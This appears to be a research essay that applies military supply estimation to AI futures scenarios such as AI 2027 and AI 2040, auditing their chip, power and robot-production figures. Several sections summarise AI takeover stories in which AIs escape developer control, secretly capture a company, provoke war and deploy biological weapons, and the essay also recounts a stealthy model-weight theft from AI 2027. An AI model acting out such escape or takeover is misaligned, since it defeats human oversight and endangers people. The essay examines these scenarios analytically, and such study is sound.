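The 2 stands for the hours spent loading and unloading, and 22.5 miles is half the distance a truck covers in an hour, because the truck also has to drive back. With a 12-hour workday, the range is about 71 miles. Martin and colleagues also suggest that drivers might work up to 50% longer at the start of an invasion. An 18-hour workday extends the range to 129 miles, which is beyond Kyiv even from depots 20 miles behind the border, so the assumption about how long drivers can work can change whether the plan is judged feasible.

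### What the 2022 invasion tested

The first advances fit Vershinin's forecast fairly well. In March 2022 he reported in Modern War Institute's *Russia’s Logistical Problems May Slow Down Russia’s Advance* that Russian spearheads had gone up to 120 miles in two days, used up the supplies they carried, and halted for several days. Schwartz, Fink and colleagues (2023) found in *Russian Military Logistics in the Ukraine War* that the advances of about 90 miles towards Kyiv and about 120 miles towards Kherson were about as far as analysts thought trucks could resupply. East of Kyiv, where Ukrainian troops held the towns on the railways, Russian forces could not get more than 90 to 100 kilometres from their supply depots. They did better in the south, where they had railway lines from Crimea. Reports that the army was using commandeered civilian trucks began in April.

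But the advance on Kyiv had so many other problems that it is a poor test of a single estimate. Most units got their orders only a day before the invasion, without enough fuel, food or maps. One column of vehicles up to 40 miles long sat almost motionless outside the city, and the Ukrainians ambushed supply convoys from positions the Russians had bypassed. Skoglund, Listou and Ekström (2022), in *Russian Logistics in the Ukrainian War*, think the original plan to take Kyiv was probably well supplied. In their view, the operation failed first, and the Russians then improvised a different one that they could not supply. This is compatible with the truck arithmetic, because the Russians would not have had time to run out of shells if the government had fallen in three days.

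Vershinin's second forecast was less accurate. He wrote in March that the Russians would probably overcome their supply problems once they had captured working railways, and could then attack for another 90 to 120 miles. He warned that Kyiv would take longer, because they first had to clear Chernihiv and Nizhyn. They never did, and by 2 April they had withdrawn from the Kyiv front. He had been roughly right about how far the trucks could go, but he could not predict from that who would win the battle.

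Estimates of ammunition were as uncertain as in 1942. Martin and colleagues cite Ukrainian sources who said Russia fired about 60,000 rockets and shells a day in the Donbas offensive that followed. Schwartz and colleagues cite British researchers who put the figure at about 20,000 artillery rounds a day, with peaks above 32,000. The higher estimate includes rockets, which may explain part of the difference. Martin and colleagues also repeat reports from the winter that Russia might have only "one more month of ammunition". In September 2023, Schwartz and colleagues judged that Russian supply had generally been sufficient for the war, despite lasting problems.

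Analysts who started after the failure at Kyiv had an easier job. *Logistics Determine Your Destiny*, a Modern War Institute article by Michael Hugos and others, describes computer simulations of four possible Russian plans. In the simulations, the attack on Kyiv failed for lack of trucks, and the plan most likely to succeed was seizing the east, which the Russians were by then attempting. But the article lists as an assumption that the Russian army lacks the trucks to meet its needs more than 160 kilometres from a railhead, and then reports as a result that it lacks the trucks to support a major attack beyond that distance. The central finding was therefore already among the inputs, though the maps and convoy routes add useful detail.

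### Van Creveld's doubts, and doubts about van Creveld

Van Creveld would not have expected much from any of these forecasts, because he thought preparation had little to do with success. He supports this view with a series of campaigns under the heading "The pitfalls of planning". Napoleon won in 1805 and 1809 after almost no preparation. He prepared for his invasion of Russia more thoroughly than anyone had prepared for a war before, but it was a disaster. Rommel had less than six weeks to prepare for Africa, while German staff officers spent years planning for 1914.

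These examples do not show that planning is useless. Commanders prepare more for harder campaigns, so a well-prepared campaign can fail even if the preparation helped. Napoleon's invasion of Russia might have failed sooner without it. Van Creveld says he deliberately chose some of the most spectacular mobile campaigns of all time, which favours commanders who improvised and succeeded. Book and Sword adds that he never explains what the Allied planners of 1944 should have done with their time instead, and that *Supplying War* scatters numbers through the text as decoration and never presents them systematically.

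Van Creveld wrote that ammunition made up less than 1 per cent of an army's supplies as late as 1870, and that food made up only 8 to 12 per cent by the end of the Second World War. John Lynn, who edited *Feeding Mars*, a rival history of military supply, called these figures misleading because the total had grown enormously in the meantime and now included fuel and building materials, so food's share could fall even if soldiers ate as much as ever.

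Lynn then made a similar mistake, according to Davie's fortieth-anniversary review of *Supplying War*. Lynn calculated that fodder made up 90 per cent of an early modern army's supplies, which would mean that the share of "fuel" had fallen by the 1940s. He allowed each horse 50 pounds of green fodder a day, but that figure applied only to the six to eight weeks before the harvest. Afterwards a horse ate about 20 pounds of dry fodder a day.

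Davie redoes the calculation for an army with 40,000 horses. After the harvest, the horses need 800,000 pounds of fodder a day and the people need 225,000 pounds of food, so fodder is 78 per cent of the weight. But the army collects fodder about 5 miles from camp, while food may come from a magazine (a supply store) 50 miles away. Multiplying weight by distance gives 4 million pound-miles for fodder and about 11 million for food, so fodder is about a quarter of the transport work. If the food also comes from a nearby town, fodder's share rises again.

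All of these shares are correct for some purpose. Weight matters for loading wagons, while weight times distance matters for deciding how many to buy. An analyst who uses the wrong share will misidentify the binding constraint. On the larger dispute, Davie thinks that van Creveld exaggerated how much armies took from the surrounding country, and that Lynn underestimated the effort of hauling flour from distant stores.

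### Which campaigns get audited

Historians mostly study the logistics of campaigns that failed. Ryan Baker, a researcher on military logistics, pointed this out in the second week of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, in Good Authority's *The Russian invasion has some logistical problems. That doesn’t mean it’s doomed*. The 1991 ground war against Iraq lasted just over four days, and on the third an American armoured division nearly ran out of fuel. Soldiers trained for other jobs drove an emergency convoy of fuel tankers for 18 hours to resupply it. In 2003 the US 3rd Infantry Division expected its first resupply two days into the invasion of Iraq but got it after six, when some units had only a few hours of food and water left. Newspapers worried that the invasion might stall, but it succeeded, and few people now remember the shortage.

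Shortages in failed offensives are often cited as evidence that supply usually decides campaigns, but they are weak evidence if successful offensives run short just as often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight in ten offensives run seriously short of something, whether they win or lose. A historian who studies forty failures will find shortages in about thirty-two and may conclude that supply was decisive, though he would have found the same proportion among victories. For the same reason, Vershinin deserves little credit for predicting that the Russians would have to pause, since nearly every army does, although predicting roughly where they would pause was harder.

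Baker suggests looking at how shortages develop. In successful operations they are common but isolated, and in failing ones they grow in number and size until the army cannot go on. This test is sensible, but it is more useful in the fourth week of a campaign than in the second, and it cannot be used before the campaign starts.

An estimate that stops a plan is never tested. Eisenhower refused the drive on Berlin, so nobody can know whether his supply staff had the limit right. If staffs are often too cautious, the evidence is mainly in the cases where a commander ignored them, and when those plans worked, people remember the commander's boldness rather than the error in the estimate.

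### When to trust an estimate

The most reliable inputs in these cases were rates measured on one's own side or in ordinary work, such as the load of a train or the labour needed to repair a quay. Even these rates can mislead if a shortage kept them low. *Retrospect* describes how the War Department trimmed the European armies' requests for ammunition based on how much they had fired before, although they had fired so little because they lacked shells. Estimates of an enemy's consumption are far less reliable and can be wrong by a factor of three or even eight.

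A feasibility estimate is reliable only if the gap between need and capacity is wider than such errors. On the RAND figures, whether a Russian army can be supplied 90 miles from its depots depends on how many hours its drivers work each day. At 300 miles, roughly the distance across Ukraine from north to south, the same trucks would deliver a third of what the army needs if the drivers work twelve hours a day, and half if they work eighteen. No plausible change to the working day would close that gap, so the conclusion that the trucks could not supply the army at that distance is much more reliable.

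But it is only safe if the army can't get what it needs another way and can't manage with less. At Stalingrad, the German commander Friedrich Paulus asked for 700 tons a day by air for the equivalent of ten divisions, about half of what the 1942 analysts had allowed for one division in heavy fighting. He still had stores, and expected to need 1,500 tons a day when they ran out. Armies can also seize food, civilian trucks and railways, but finding a substitute for artillery shells is much harder.

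An army usually needs time to arrange substitutes for what it lacks, so a logistics estimate is more dependable for the next two weeks than for the next six months. Within three to four weeks of invading Ukraine, the Russians began to run trains on captured lines. They then moved their main effort to the Donbas, close to their own railways, and supplied their guns there with hundreds of thousands of shells a month. The army was still short of trucks, but it no longer needed them to carry everything so far.

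## Which physical steps do AI scenarios describe, and which do they quantify?

AI scenarios mostly describe what AI systems can do and how companies and governments respond. But the best-known ones also depend on building data centres and power stations at first, and robots and factories later. A supply officer would mark each of these steps and look for an amount, a date and a reason to believe that the amount could be ready by then. How much it matters if one of these is missing depends on the scenario's purpose.

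### Forecasts, illustrations and recommendations

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast whose stated goal is "predictive accuracy". It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AIs take over its research during 2027 and by December are a superintelligence, much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings: in "race", the AIs build a robot economy and kill almost everyone in 2030, and in "slowdown", humans keep control.

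The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The announcement, *AI 2040*, describes the plan as "a recommendation, not a prediction".

Two other texts from 2025 illustrate how an AI takeover could happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares include a takeover story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to show one way a superintelligence might defeat humanity. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tells readers that his short story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* is not a prediction.

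A forecast that omits a physical step usually omits the time that step takes. If robot factories need two years that nobody counted, the predicted events could still happen, but perhaps two years later than forecast. But the forecaster may have allowed for the step without describing it, for example by choosing a slow overall growth rate.

An illustrative scenario only has to show that something of the kind could happen. A gap in it does little harm unless every way of reaching the same outcome depends on the missing step, in which case the harm is serious.

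A recommendation is closest to a military plan, because people are supposed to carry it out. If it leaves out the electricians and transformers it requires, the people who have to find them will discover the shortage halfway through.

### What AI 2027 calculates about computing power

*AI 2027* has five research supplements, on computing power, timelines, the speed of AI progress, AI goals and security. According to its *Research* page, they support forecasts that the main text could not fully justify. None is about robot manufacturing.

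The supplement on computing power, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), is the closest thing in these scenarios to a logistics feasibility analysis. It measures the world's stock of AI chips in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the processing power of one H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2024. Dean expects the stock to grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year, from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

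He reaches this rate by going through the supply chain link by link:

1. Chips become more efficient, so the same area of silicon does 1.35 times as much work each year.
2. Factories have plenty of room to make the silicon wafers. In 2023 AI chips took at most 3 per cent of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and would take no more than about 40 per cent by 2027.
3. Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, could double each year. Newer designs are harder to make, which cuts the growth to about 1.65 times.
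4. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, grows at the same reduced rate for the same reason.
5. Packaging and memory are therefore the binding constraints, and 1.35 times 1.65 gives an annual growth rate of about 2.2.

Dean also expects wafer supply to become the constraint after 2027, slowing growth in chip production from 1.65x to around 1.25x a year. His yearly tables stop at the end of 2027, just before the scenario's factories begin to expand.

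He treats electricity more briefly. He multiplies the number of chips by the power each one draws and gets about 60 gigawatts for AI worldwide at the end of 2027. Some 50 of those would be in the United States, around 3.5 per cent of the country's total generating capacity. The forecast estimates this demand but does not model the turbines, transformers and grid connections that could be ready at the sites by then.

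For 2026, Dean's table gives 29 gigawatts worldwide, while the main scenario gives 38, about 30 per cent more. The main scenario gives OpenBrain 6 gigawatts that year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports similar outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026.

*AI 2027* describes the transport of data more precisely than any other kind of transport. In February 2027, Chinese agents steal one of OpenBrain's models, a file of about 3 terabytes. They copy it in pieces of roughly 100 gigabytes from some 25 servers and keep each transfer below 1 gigabyte a second to avoid a visible surge in traffic. Each piece leaves in a couple of minutes, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. The passage gives the size of the load, the number of servers and the transfer rate, so a reader can check the timing.

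### What AI 2027 says about robots

There is no comparable calculation for robot production. In the race ending, both countries set up special economic zones in 2028, where AIs plan the factories and the usual regulations do not apply. Human workers build the factories, following instructions the AIs send to their phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month, compared with about 16,000 humanoid robots in all of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*.

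The slowdown ending includes slightly more arithmetic. In February 2028 the designs are ready, and AI 2027 says "The bottleneck is physical". The United States makes about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain starts the conversion, and projections put output at a million robots a month by mid-2028, six months earlier than in the race ending.

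The first figure is based on a factory making one robot in place of each car. At that rate, making a million robots a month would require every car factory in the country. New factories or simpler robots could make up the shortfall. The total also includes vehicles and assembly-line equipment as well as humanoids, but the main text does not break it down. Even if the first conversions had been complete in February, output would have had to double about every six weeks to reach a million by mid-year.

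That is much faster than the growth rate Kokotajlo and colleagues give for the robot economy as a whole. They think it would double in about a year if it had to supply itself, and sooner if it could trade with the human economy. The two rates are compatible because converting a factory redirects existing machines and workers, which an economy can only do once.

They support the one-year figure with comparisons. The human economy doubles in about twenty years, and China's has sometimes doubled in less than ten. A car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. Plants and insects can double in weeks, and bacteria in hours. They conclude that the robot economy might eventually double much faster than once a year, but add that this is hard to predict.

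These comparisons range from hours to decades, and only the car factory is near the chosen figure. That comparison is also incomplete, because a car factory does not make its own presses or the steel, chips and electricity it uses. A full doubling would require all the suppliers to double as well, including the mines, and the slowest of them would determine how long it took.

The later part of the race ending in AI 2027 seems to require growth well beyond the stated rate. AI 2027 describes economic growth speeding up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold, which would cut a doubling time of twenty years to about eight months. Starting from a million robots a month, that growth would produce some 20 million robots during 2029. Yet by early 2030 the robot economy has filled all the zones and "large parts of the ocean". If that means even a tenth of the ocean, each robot would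 have more than a square kilometre of it. Either the doubling time had fallen much further, which AI 2027 treats as possible, or factories and solar panels took up nearly all of the space. The main text gives no robot count for 2029 or 2030 that would show which explanation is right.

Some steps have no production figures. Swarms of insect-sized drones appear in 2029 and a dozen biological weapons in 2030, with no account of where they were made or how much material they needed. These omissions are small if the robot build-up is right, because by then the AIs control a huge industrial economy, but much larger if it is not.

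### What Plan A has to move and build

*AI 2040: Plan A* begins with a logistics task, finding and moving nearly all the world's AI chips. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, describes the process in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments would take joint control of the few factories that make the chips, trace existing chips through customer records, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. By the plan's estimate, they could find 98.5 per cent of the chips. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready.

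The AI Futures Project thinks a country that hid the missing 1.5 per cent of the world's AI chips and used them to train a dangerous AI would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. On Dean's figure for 2027, that share would be 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than he thought the leading AI company was using on average in 2025. The estimate of more than a decade therefore depends on how fast the secret project could improve its methods as well as on how many chips it had.

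The plan also puts China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so that each side could destroy or lose its computing power if the deal collapsed. Power stations, railways and construction crews would have to be in place in Mongolia before the agreement could work as intended.

According to a footnote in the scenario, the world economy grows about 200-fold over the 2030s in the group's economic model, even with the treaty's limits on AI progress and robot production, and would grow more without them. That is about 70 per cent a year, or a doubling every sixteen months. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the growth at "roughly doubling every year", which would be a thousandfold increase over ten years. A payment to every citizen, tied to computing power, rises faster still, from $25,000 a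 year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. That is a 64-fold increase in two years, or a doubling every four months. The figures could all be correct if growth is very uneven, but much would then depend on a few years in the middle of the decade.

More than a dozen supplements accompany the plan, including one on its economics, so it shows more of its working than *AI 2027* does. Its physical assumptions also matter in a different way. A limit on robot production has an effect only if factories could otherwise exceed it. If they couldn't, the treaty would still control the chips, and slow growth might even make the treaty safer. But the promised wealth would arrive late, and Alexander's main argument for the plan is that the gains from AI would be large enough to satisfy everyone. A shortage of copper or transformers would therefore weaken political support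 for the plan before it affected the inspections.

One contributor to the plan, commenting below the AI Futures Project's announcement, prefers a version in which governments heavily restrict the supply of computing power instead of building many data centres. He thinks this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

### Two takeover stories

The stories by Yudkowsky and Soares and by Clymer are mainly narrative, and neither comes with a production model like Dean's. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI escapes its developer's control, gathers money and computing power, and releases an engineered disease. Robots gradually replace the weakened human workforce. In Clymer's story, an AI secretly takes control of the company that made it, helps cause a war between the United States and China, and uses biological weapons.

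This fault matters much less in an illustration than it would in a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the outcome is easier to predict than the route, just as a chess player can expect to lose to a much stronger program without knowing which moves it will make. Showing that one laboratory in the story could not have been ready in time rules out only one route. To challenge the book's conclusion on supply grounds, a critic would have to identify something that every route needs. The obvious candidate is keeping power stations running once the people who operate them are gone, though whether a takeover would need its own industry is a separate question.

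The table sets out the main physical steps in the four texts.

| Scenario | Physical steps | Resources needed | Quantity and date | Growth implied | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (forecast) | Data centres, then robot factories | AI chips, electricity, car factories, machinery | 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027; a million robots a month by the end of 2028 | Chips 2.25 times a year; robot economy doubles in under a year | Detailed for chips, demand only for electricity, comparisons for robots |
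| *AI 2040: Plan A* (recommendation) | Moving chips to inspected sites, then a robot economy in special zones | Inspectors, monitoring equipment, data centres, robots | 98.5% of chips found; world economy about 200 times larger over the 2030s | About 70% a year on average | An economic model and over a dozen supplements |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (illustration) | Spread of the AI, a disease, robots replacing workers | Computing power, laboratories, robots | No production schedule | – | Narrative |
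| *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (illustration) | Capture of the developer, war, biological weapons | Computing power, laboratories, weapons | Takeover in about two years; no production schedule | – | Narrative |

### The missing half

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, sees the same imbalance in the wider debate. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) starts from AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's prediction that within a year or two of taking over invention, AIs would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft.

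Epoch AI divides the prediction into two claims. The first is that AIs would quickly become far more capable than human experts once they automated AI research, which Epoch finds quite plausible. The second is that enough of these AIs could build the technologies within a couple of years, which assumes that a shortage of very good workers is the main thing holding technology back. Epoch thinks people have studied the first claim closely but have rarely worked out how hard any particular technology would be to build.

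It proposes that some researchers do this in three steps:

1. Choose a specific technology and define it concretely. One example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and sends them on.
2. State assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

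A military staff works in much the same order, with an objective in place of the technology and available forces in place of the AI workers. The second step is especially useful, since two people may disagree about a robot build-up only because they are imagining different AIs.

In response to the objection that people have already done this work, Epoch AI argues that most of it answers other questions. Economists have estimated AI's effect on GDP, but a hundredfold rise in GDP would not show whether AIs could make nanotechnology. Other writers point to fast-reproducing organisms such as fruit flies, whose populations can double in days. Epoch AI accepts this as proof that physical things can double fast, but considers it weak evidence about AI. This criticism applies directly to the plants, insects and bacteria in *AI 2027*.

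The nearest precedent is exploratory engineering, in which researchers work out a detailed route to a technology that does not yet exist. For example, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg used a probe design from the 1980s and a method for dismantling planets to argue that humanity could start to colonise the reachable universe within decades. Epoch AI knows of only one public study that adds explicit assumptions about AI. In it, Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double on a scale of weeks.

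Epoch AI cites two successful predictions in response to another objection, that the future is too uncertain for such studies to be worth doing. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel and that gunpowder could not. Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites above the equator could relay signals around most of the world, about 19 years before it was done. The group admits that it picked these cases because they succeeded.

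Both examples are good evidence that engineers can show in advance that something is possible, but poor evidence that anyone can predict how long it will take, since nobody could have calculated the 41 years from Tsiolkovsky's equation. Epoch AI partly concedes this when it says that finding a plausible route is easier than giving a date. But its third step is to estimate the time or the resources required, and a dated scenario such as *AI 2027* needs the time estimate. The resource estimate is probably more reliable, because an analyst can compare it with what mines and factories already produce.

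### The authors' defences and revisions

The best defence of *AI 2027* is that its most important step needs few new factories. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, accepts that construction times and regulations would slow AIs that had to automate the economy as they improved. But the scenario's AIs improve mainly through better software, on computers that OpenBrain already has or will soon get. They become superintelligent while the rest of the world has hardly changed, and face the physical limits only afterwards. If the scenario is too optimistic about robots, the events of 2028 to 2030 would therefore happen later, but those of 2027 would stay the same.

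Alexander bases his timeline for producing the robots themselves on the American war economy. The government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run, and three years later the factory was producing a bomber an hour. Ford had almost unlimited money, government support, capable managers and existing factories to draw on. Alexander expects superintelligences to have all of these, and notes that OpenAI was already worth more in 2025 than all American car companies except Tesla combined. On this reasoning, superintelligence might need one year where officials in the 1940s needed three. Alexander says he is sceptical of this himself, but can object only on "vague heuristics".

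One objection is that Willow Run shows only what one factory can do when it has priority over others, whereas *AI 2027* compares its build-up to the conversion of whole economies. The American programme of 1942 was too large as a whole, even though output of some items ran ahead of schedule. Superintelligent planners would coordinate far better than the separate agencies of 1942 did, which would remove much of the waste, but they would still have to divide the same copper and machine tools among all the factories until new supplies arrived.

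The robot figures have some analysis behind them, but it is not in the scenario. Alexander refers readers who want the calculations to an essay by Benjamin Todd on how quickly robots could scale up, and the scenario recommends a few pages on the industrial explosion by the research group Forethought.

The authors have revised the scenario several times. In July 2025 they moved their median date for an AI that could replace the best human programmers a year and a half later. In November they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In December they corrected a graph of AI's progress on coding tasks. *AI 2040* now has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments do not intervene. These changes all concern how soon AI will reach a given level of skill. None of the dated notes in the main text revises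 the million robots a month or the one-year doubling time.

If the robot build-up still took a year after superintelligence, the later date would move the build-up to about 2031. It would then be somewhat easier, because ordinary companies would have had three more years to expand robot production before the AIs took over.

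## How fast can computing power and its electricity supply grow?

Before AIs can plan robot factories, people have to build and power the computers they run on. One factory makes the chips, a second joins them to memory, builders put up a data centre, and a power company connects it. The slowest of these steps limits how fast computing power can grow, just as the slowest port or railway limits a military supply line.

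Epoch AI produces most of the public estimates of this supply. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its newest chip, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

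The capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, has grown faster than computing power. According to Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, this capacity grew by a factor of 4.6 while computing power grew by a factor of 2.6. The average unit of computing power therefore became about 1.8 times as good at running agents. Much of this improvement came from newer chips, which move data in and out of memory faster.

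### Silicon, packaging and memory

Of the parts needed to expand computing power, advanced silicon wafers limit growth the least. Epoch AI estimates that the world made 3.2 to 3.5 million of them in the year to August 2025, and that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12 per cent. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment took most of the rest. AI companies could in principle get eight times as many wafers without new factories by outbidding other buyers. They could not do that all at once, and production lines were already busy.

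TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Capacity grew by a factor of about 2.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but the constraint eased as TSMC expanded.

Memory then became the constraint. The four designers used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025, partly because each new chip carries more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. Sales of this memory rose from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, and it now accounts for well over half of what the designers spend on chip components. All three suppliers are effectively sold out, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay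 for SK Hynix's new production lines. Epoch expects the shortage to last through 2027 and wafers to become scarcer over the next few years.

Phone buyers are paying part of the cost of AI's demand for memory. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity, Android Authority reported in December 2026. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29 per cent more in 2026, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14 per cent. Memory makers can switch existing lines to AI orders faster than they can build new ones, which helps AI companies for a while, but each line can be switched only once, as with the car factories in *AI 2027*.

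One buyer's computing power can still grow much faster than the total. For example, Josh You found in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that shipments of Google's chips, which Broadcom produces, doubled in computing power between Broadcom's second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65 per cent, to roughly 800,000, and more powerful designs accounted for the rest of the increase.

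These links have short lead times if the factories already exist, but building a new wafer or memory factory takes years. A wafer leaves the silicon line about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and reaches packaging about 8 weeks before. Installation then took the cloud company CoreWeave about three months in early 2025, and only weeks by the end of the year. A chip can therefore go from the silicon line to a paying customer within about seven months.

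### Sites and electricity

Companies have built data centres at least as fast as the chips have arrived. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis grew from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 200,000 by February 2025. Epoch ranks its successor, Colossus 2, as the largest operating data centre by power capacity in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers.

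Electricity is harder to assess because nobody publishes a total for AI, but OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate. The company had 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Power per H100-equivalent therefore fell by 28 per cent, from 1.55 kilowatts to 1.12. If the world's chips used power at OpenAI's 2025 rate, and that rate fell by the same percentage in 2026, each H100-equivalent would need about 0.8 kilowatts by the end of 2026.

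With about 39 million units running by then (a number derived in the section after next), AI would draw about 31 gigawatts worldwide, 13 more than a year earlier. Without any gain in efficiency, it would draw 44 gigawatts. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022. At that share, American grids and private generators would have to supply about 10 gigawatts more for AI than a year earlier.

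Ten gigawatts is manageable for a country that builds several times as much generating capacity each year. But most of the new capacity cannot run a data centre around the clock. The US Energy Information Administration counted 64 gigawatts of capacity that developers planned to add in 2025, of which about 50 were solar panels and batteries and only 4.4 were gas.

The long lead times are for electrical equipment and grid connections. The International Energy Agency reported in *Energy and AI* (2025) that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, and that waits for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. It estimated that about a fifth of planned data-centre projects were at risk of delay. In the United States, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical power plant completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from requesting a grid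 connection to starting operation, up from under two years in 2008. A data centre applies as a customer and joins a different queue, but it needs many of the same transformers and lines.

A company that cannot wait for grid power can install gas turbines on its own site, as xAI did in Memphis. Trucks served a similar purpose for the Allies in 1944, when the railways had fallen behind. But turbines also have a waiting list. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, had about 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations at the end of 2025 and was aiming to produce 20 gigawatts a year. At that rate, a new customer would wait about four years.

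| Link | Latest capacity | Growth | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | 3.2–3.5 million a year, about 12% for AI (2025) | AI's share can rise by outbidding others | 16 weeks; years for a new factory |
| Packaging | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month (end of 2025) | 1.9 times in 2025 | 8 weeks |
| High-bandwidth memory | $35 billion of sales (2025) | 1.9 times by value in 2025 | Suppliers sold out; years for a new factory |
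| Data centres | Largest site 946 megawatts (September 2026) | Largest site doubles every 7 months | Weeks to 3 months to install chips in a finished hall |
| Electricity for AI | Roughly 31–44 gigawatts (end of 2026) | About 13 gigawatts added in 2026 | About 4 years for a turbine, 4–8 for a transmission line |

Memory is probably the main limit on the growth of computing power worldwide at the end of 2026. If electricity were holding everyone back, finished chips would pile up in warehouses, and buyers would have little reason to help pay for new memory production lines. Electricity is already the limit at some sites. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in late 2025 that his company might have chips in stock that it could not plug in. Electricity could become the main limit worldwide in 2027 or 2028. If chip sales keep growing at the present rate, AI will need about 25 more gigawatts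 in 2027, nearly double the increase in 2026, and companies had to order much of the equipment for that several years ago.

Money could also limit growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts spending on AI chips and data centres at nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3 per cent of American GDP, and rising by about 70 per cent a year. Three more years at that rate would bring it to almost $5 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that investment by five of the largest builders was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends increasingly on lenders and shareholders.

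### AI 2027's forecast against what was built

Dean forecast tenfold growth between March 2025 and December 2027. At a constant growth rate, that would mean 19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 43 million at the end of 2026.

Epoch estimates that companies had sold chips worth about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If a chip takes one quarter to install, about 16 million of these were running, and the other 4 million or so were sold in the last quarter. With growth of 2.5 times a year, each quarter's sales are 1.26 times those of the quarter before. Quarterly sales in 2026 would then be 5, 6.3, 7.9 and 10 million, a total of 29 million.

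| End of year | AI 2027 forecast | Sold | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 19 million | 20 million | 16 million |
| 2026 | 43 million | 49 million | 39 million |
| 2027 | 100 million | 122 million | 98 million |

The figures for 2026 and 2027 are projected from Epoch's growth rate, so they are estimates of what companies will have sold. If installation takes two quarters, only 31 million are running at the end of 2026, and the forecast is more than a third too high. But on the central assumption it is off by about 10 per cent after 21 months, which is very good for a logistics estimate. Dean also correctly identified packaging and memory as the bottlenecks.

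His electricity figure is also plausible. His 29 gigawatts for 2026 is slightly below the range of 31 to 44 estimated above, and the main scenario's 38 is within it. But that range is based on the efficiency of one company, OpenAI, whose chips are probably newer than average.

Unlike the American analysts of 1942, Dean could take his rates from suppliers who publish their sales and expansion plans, and he did not have to guess what an enemy was doing. If his chip forecast is good, critics cannot dismiss the scenario's 2027 events for lack of hardware, but the forecast is little evidence that *AI 2027* is right about what the AIs will do with the chips.

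### From chips to AI workers

Chips matter to the scenarios mainly because of how many AI workers they can run. The conversion is a short chain of planning factors:

AI workers = chips running × share used for agents × text per chip ÷ text per worker

Models process text in tokens, pieces of about three-quarters of a word. Suppose that a fifth of the world's running chips serve agents, that each H100-equivalent produces 1,000 tokens a second, and that a busy agent needs 100 tokens a second. These figures are invented but plausible. Each H100-equivalent serving agents could then run 10 at once, so a fifth of the 39 million units of late 2026 would support 78 million AI workers, able to work around the clock. If agents thought ten times as long about each step, the number would fall to 7.8 million.

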